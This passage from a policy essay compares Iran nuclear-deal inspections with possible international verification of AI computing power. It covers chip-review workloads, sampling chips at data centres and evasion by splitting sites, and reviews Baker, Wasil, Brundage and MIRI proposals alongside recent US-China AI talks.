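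The Iran channel received 52 proposals in almost ten years. In its busiest half-year it received 13, and a decision took about 33 working days. The United States approved 879,000 chips for China in six months, a rate of about 1.76 million a year. The workload for a chip channel depends on how many chips each proposal covers. The last column is the yearly number of proposals multiplied by 33 and divided by 250 working days.

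| Chips in each proposal | Proposals a year | Under review at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,760,000 | 230,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,760 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 176 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Iran channel at its busiest | 26 | 3 |

If each proposal covered 1,000 chips, reviewers would receive seven new cases every working day. If each covered 10,000, they would have about seven times the Iran channel's peak load, which a larger staff could probably manage. BIS expected its January rule to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, so large orders seem to be normal in this trade. These figures cover only American-approved sales to China, and a channel for all advanced chips worldwide would have far more to review.

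The need for consensus may be a bigger obstacle than volume. The Iran group worked partly because so little money was at stake. When a measuring machine was refused, a German exporter lost one modest sale, whereas refusing an order for 10,000 chips could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and delay a data centre for months. Members would also learn which companies were building what, including companies that compete with firms from their own countries.

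China's seat would matter less than Iran's did. Iran wanted to import and could not, while China has been restricting imports the United States had already approved. A veto would only formalise what China's import licences do now. If Chinese companies do not want the chips, or their government would rather they bought Chinese ones, access to a channel is a weak reward for accepting inspectors. Iranian factories had likewise learned to do without the listed goods and sent few proposals.

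### Thresholds, bulk approvals and counting by site

The simplest change would be to approve data centres instead of shipments. The group could allow a site to hold up to 50,000 chips for a year, and the seller would report each delivery within ten days, as suppliers to Iran had to. Small purchases would need only a notice, or nothing.

Inspectors would then have to count. They would not need to see every chip, because they could pick serial numbers at random from the delivery records and ask to be shown those chips. At a site that should hold 10,000, the number they must check to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap is:

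- about 60 if 500 chips are missing
- about 295 if 100 are missing
- about 2,600 if ten are missing

If someone took all 760 H200s needed for a secret cluster at the American threshold from one such site, a check of about 40 chips would probably expose the theft. Taking 38 from each of 20 sites would be harder to catch, because inspectors would have to check 40 at every site, or 800 in all, to have the same chance of noticing. A small team could still do this in a few days, though this assumes that the delivery records are complete and the serial numbers genuine.

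In some ways, sampling works much better for chips than for uranium. A chip cannot leak into a pipe or blow away as dust, and inspectors can tell one chip from another. But counting chips does not reveal who is using them. All 10,000 can sit in their racks while a company on another continent rents them for forbidden work. The November rule is meant to address this by measuring the computing power that a data centre provides to certain customers, but it relies on the exporter's knowledge and the operator's honesty.

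Any threshold also creates an incentive to stay just below it. If inspectors visited only sites with more than 1,000 chips, a state could build 20 sites with 900 each and connect them. MIRI warns that watching large data centres gives cheaters a reason to spread training across smaller ones. The American rule on linked data centres formally addresses this, and an agreement would need a similar clause. But inspectors would also need a way to detect the links.

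### Where the analogy fails

Iran opened its plants to inspectors, and none of the other parties opened theirs in return. China would be unlikely to accept that. James reports that domestic chips now lead its market, so it could ask for one visit to a data centre in Texas for every visit to one in Guizhou. Equal inspection would fix one fault of the Iran deal, because the United States would lose access to Chinese data centres if it withdrew. But both countries would then face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, which is how to reveal enough to prove compliance without helping an enemy. American AI companies guard their models and methods closely, especially from the Chinese officials who would be asking for access.

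Chips made in China would also never pass through an import channel, so inspectors would have to start at the factory, as the IAEA did with centrifuge rotors, and number the chips as they came off the line. They would need a starting inventory too, because China already holds chips that it bought before the restrictions, chips that it made and an unknown number that smugglers brought in. Any chips that China left off this inventory could go to a secret site without creating a discrepancy in the records.

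Chips also have mass civilian uses, which makes military use harder to detect. A country has few peaceful reasons to hold uranium enriched to 60 percent, so in Iran the material itself was a warning. But the same H200 chip can answer shoppers' questions and then train a military system. At Natanz, a detector on a pipe measured enrichment as a single percentage. Nobody has a comparable detector for a data centre, and the nearest substitutes involve learning something about the programs that customers run.

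Software also changes what a given number of chips can do. The uranium needed for a bomb is much the same as it was in 2015, so the deal could set a limit of 300 kg and leave it there for 15 years. Suppose that better programming halves the computing power needed for a certain dangerous ability every year. If this takes 10,000 chips today, it will take about 310 in five years, and a limit that looked strict at the signing will have become useless. (The rate is invented. The real one varies and is difficult to measure.)

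The parties could try to agree on a lower threshold each year, but any of them could refuse. Snapback solved a similar problem by setting in advance what would happen if nobody agreed. A compute agreement could lower its threshold automatically on a fixed schedule unless all the parties voted to keep it where it was. As the threshold fell, inspectors would have to check more sites, many of them belonging to ordinary businesses.

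A compute agreement would also have no existing treaty to fall back on. When Iran stopped applying the nuclear deal's inspection measures in February 2021, its separate safeguards agreement stayed in force, and inspectors kept measuring its uranium for another four years. If the United States or China left a compute agreement, inspectors would probably lose all their access on the same day. Negotiators could reduce this risk by putting a few basic duties, such as a yearly declaration of the largest data centres, into a separate agreement that did not depend on chip sales. Iran's experience suggests that such an agreement helps during a gradual political breakdown, though the safeguards agreement gave inspectors little protection once the bombing began.

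The Security Council could not enforce an agreement on AI computing power either. Snapback restored resolutions on Iran that the Council had adopted years before, but the Council has never adopted any on chips, and either China or the United States could veto new ones. Each country would have to punish the other's violations by itself, the United States by stopping chip sales and China perhaps by withholding the rare earths that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. Other countries would be free to ignore these penalties.

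### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear inspections

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker made an early and fairly hopeful case that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI need be no harder than the verification states had already managed for nuclear weapons. Part of that preparation was to build an incomplete inspection system early, so that governments could quickly fill the gaps once they wanted to. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues sorted ten methods by how much help they need from the state under suspicion. Satellite images need none, visits need its permission, and reporting by chips needs rules about hardware. The order also gives a rough idea of which methods would still work if that state left the agreement.

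Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025) during the bombing of Iran that June. The essay favours an international body with access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. It argues that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones because there is "only one TSMC and one ASML". TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and ASML is the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. But the IAEA had access and credibility in Iran, and this did not prevent war. Brundage concludes that such a body would not be sufficient, since it cannot tell governments what to do when a state rejects the rules.

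Events since then support that conclusion, but they have weakened one of its premises, Brundage's claim that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main findings. Iran now accuses the agency's head of consenting to the attacks, and the agency has no finding on where the enriched uranium is. The case suggests that inspectors struggle to stay credible once they have lost access.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" that inspections cannot cover. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. With AI, they might similarly be unable to tell whether a company has quietly switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Brundage thinks the ten largest data centres would be quite easy to track, the top 100 much harder, and the top 1,000 harder still.

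A longer report with Brundage among its authors is more optimistic about the technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what they do
- devices that tap the network between chips and compare the traffic with what the operator declared
- sensors that measure things like electricity use, to check that the declared work accounts for all of it
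- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They argue that each layer, if states fully developed it, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. They concede that people could probably get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems, and that nobody knows how well the other three would work against a determined state.

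The layers are technically independent, but Iran's experience suggests they could fail together. In February 2021 a single law ended several kinds of inspection there. A government leaving a compute agreement could likewise unplug the network taps, remove the sensors and forbid the interviews all at once. Intelligence agencies would continue their work, and a few whistleblowers might still come forward. After the killing of Iran's nuclear scientists, a state may also object to interviews because it doesn't want a foreign list of its best engineers to exist.

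Baker and colleagues also come closest to proposing the exchange that Iran made. They point out that American controls restrict harmless users as well as military ones, and suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. This would let American companies earn more while preserving the security aims of the bans. The January rule, with its laboratory tests and lists of remote users, is a small step in this direction. But under the rule, the exporter and the buyer make promises that the United States checks by whatever means it chooses, and China has not agreed to any of it.

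MIRI instead wants governments to be able to halt or limit AI development. It recommends starting with simple methods, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras. MIRI thinks this could begin almost at once. It is harder to show that chips running existing AI systems are not training new ones. For this, MIRI suggests having data centres log their work and rerunning part of it on computers both sides trust.

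Brundage and MIRI disagree about what to track. Brundage starts with the largest data centres, while MIRI prefers to follow the chips, because many data centres do no AI training and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain make it easier to secure. The monitoring in Iran favours doing both. Inspectors counted centrifuges in the halls and also followed rotors from the workshops, since only the second method could alert them to a secret plant. Following rotors worked as long as inspectors monitored every workshop, and chip tracking would likewise be weakened if it didn't cover Chinese factories.

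They also differ over how much warning inspectors could give. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, long enough for someone to notice. Brundage thinks a dangerous change could conceivably take hours, minutes or seconds, compared with the year of breakout time that the Iran deal was meant to ensure. If he is right, there would be no time to negotiate after an alarm, and an agreement would have to restrict in advance how much computing power anyone could switch to a forbidden use. We can't tell from the Iran case which view is correct, because that depends on how AI develops.

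A complete halt would be easier to verify than a set of permitted uses, just as inspectors could have verified an empty enrichment hall more easily than one enriching uranium to 3.67 percent. But the Security Council demanded for nine years that Iran stop enriching, and Iran did not comply. MIRI's plan faces this difficulty with two powerful states, since both would have to accept the limit.

### The talks between the United States and China

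The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but so far in very general terms. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about guardrails for AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, shortly before or during Xi's visit to Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

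Both governments published the results of that visit, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which agree closely. The countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China's account of the leaders' conversation adds that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

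Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. On the same day, the American rule on rented computing power took effect and the House committee released the Chinese buyers' names.

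None of these announced commitments provides for counting chips, visiting data centres or checking how anyone uses computing power. An incident channel depends on each side choosing to report. Neither government has offered to relax chip controls in exchange for verification. The talks are at an earlier stage than those with Iran were in November 2013, when the interim agreement capped enrichment and gave inspectors daily access to two plants. A comparable first step might be for each country to list its ten largest data centres and let the other count the chips in one of them.
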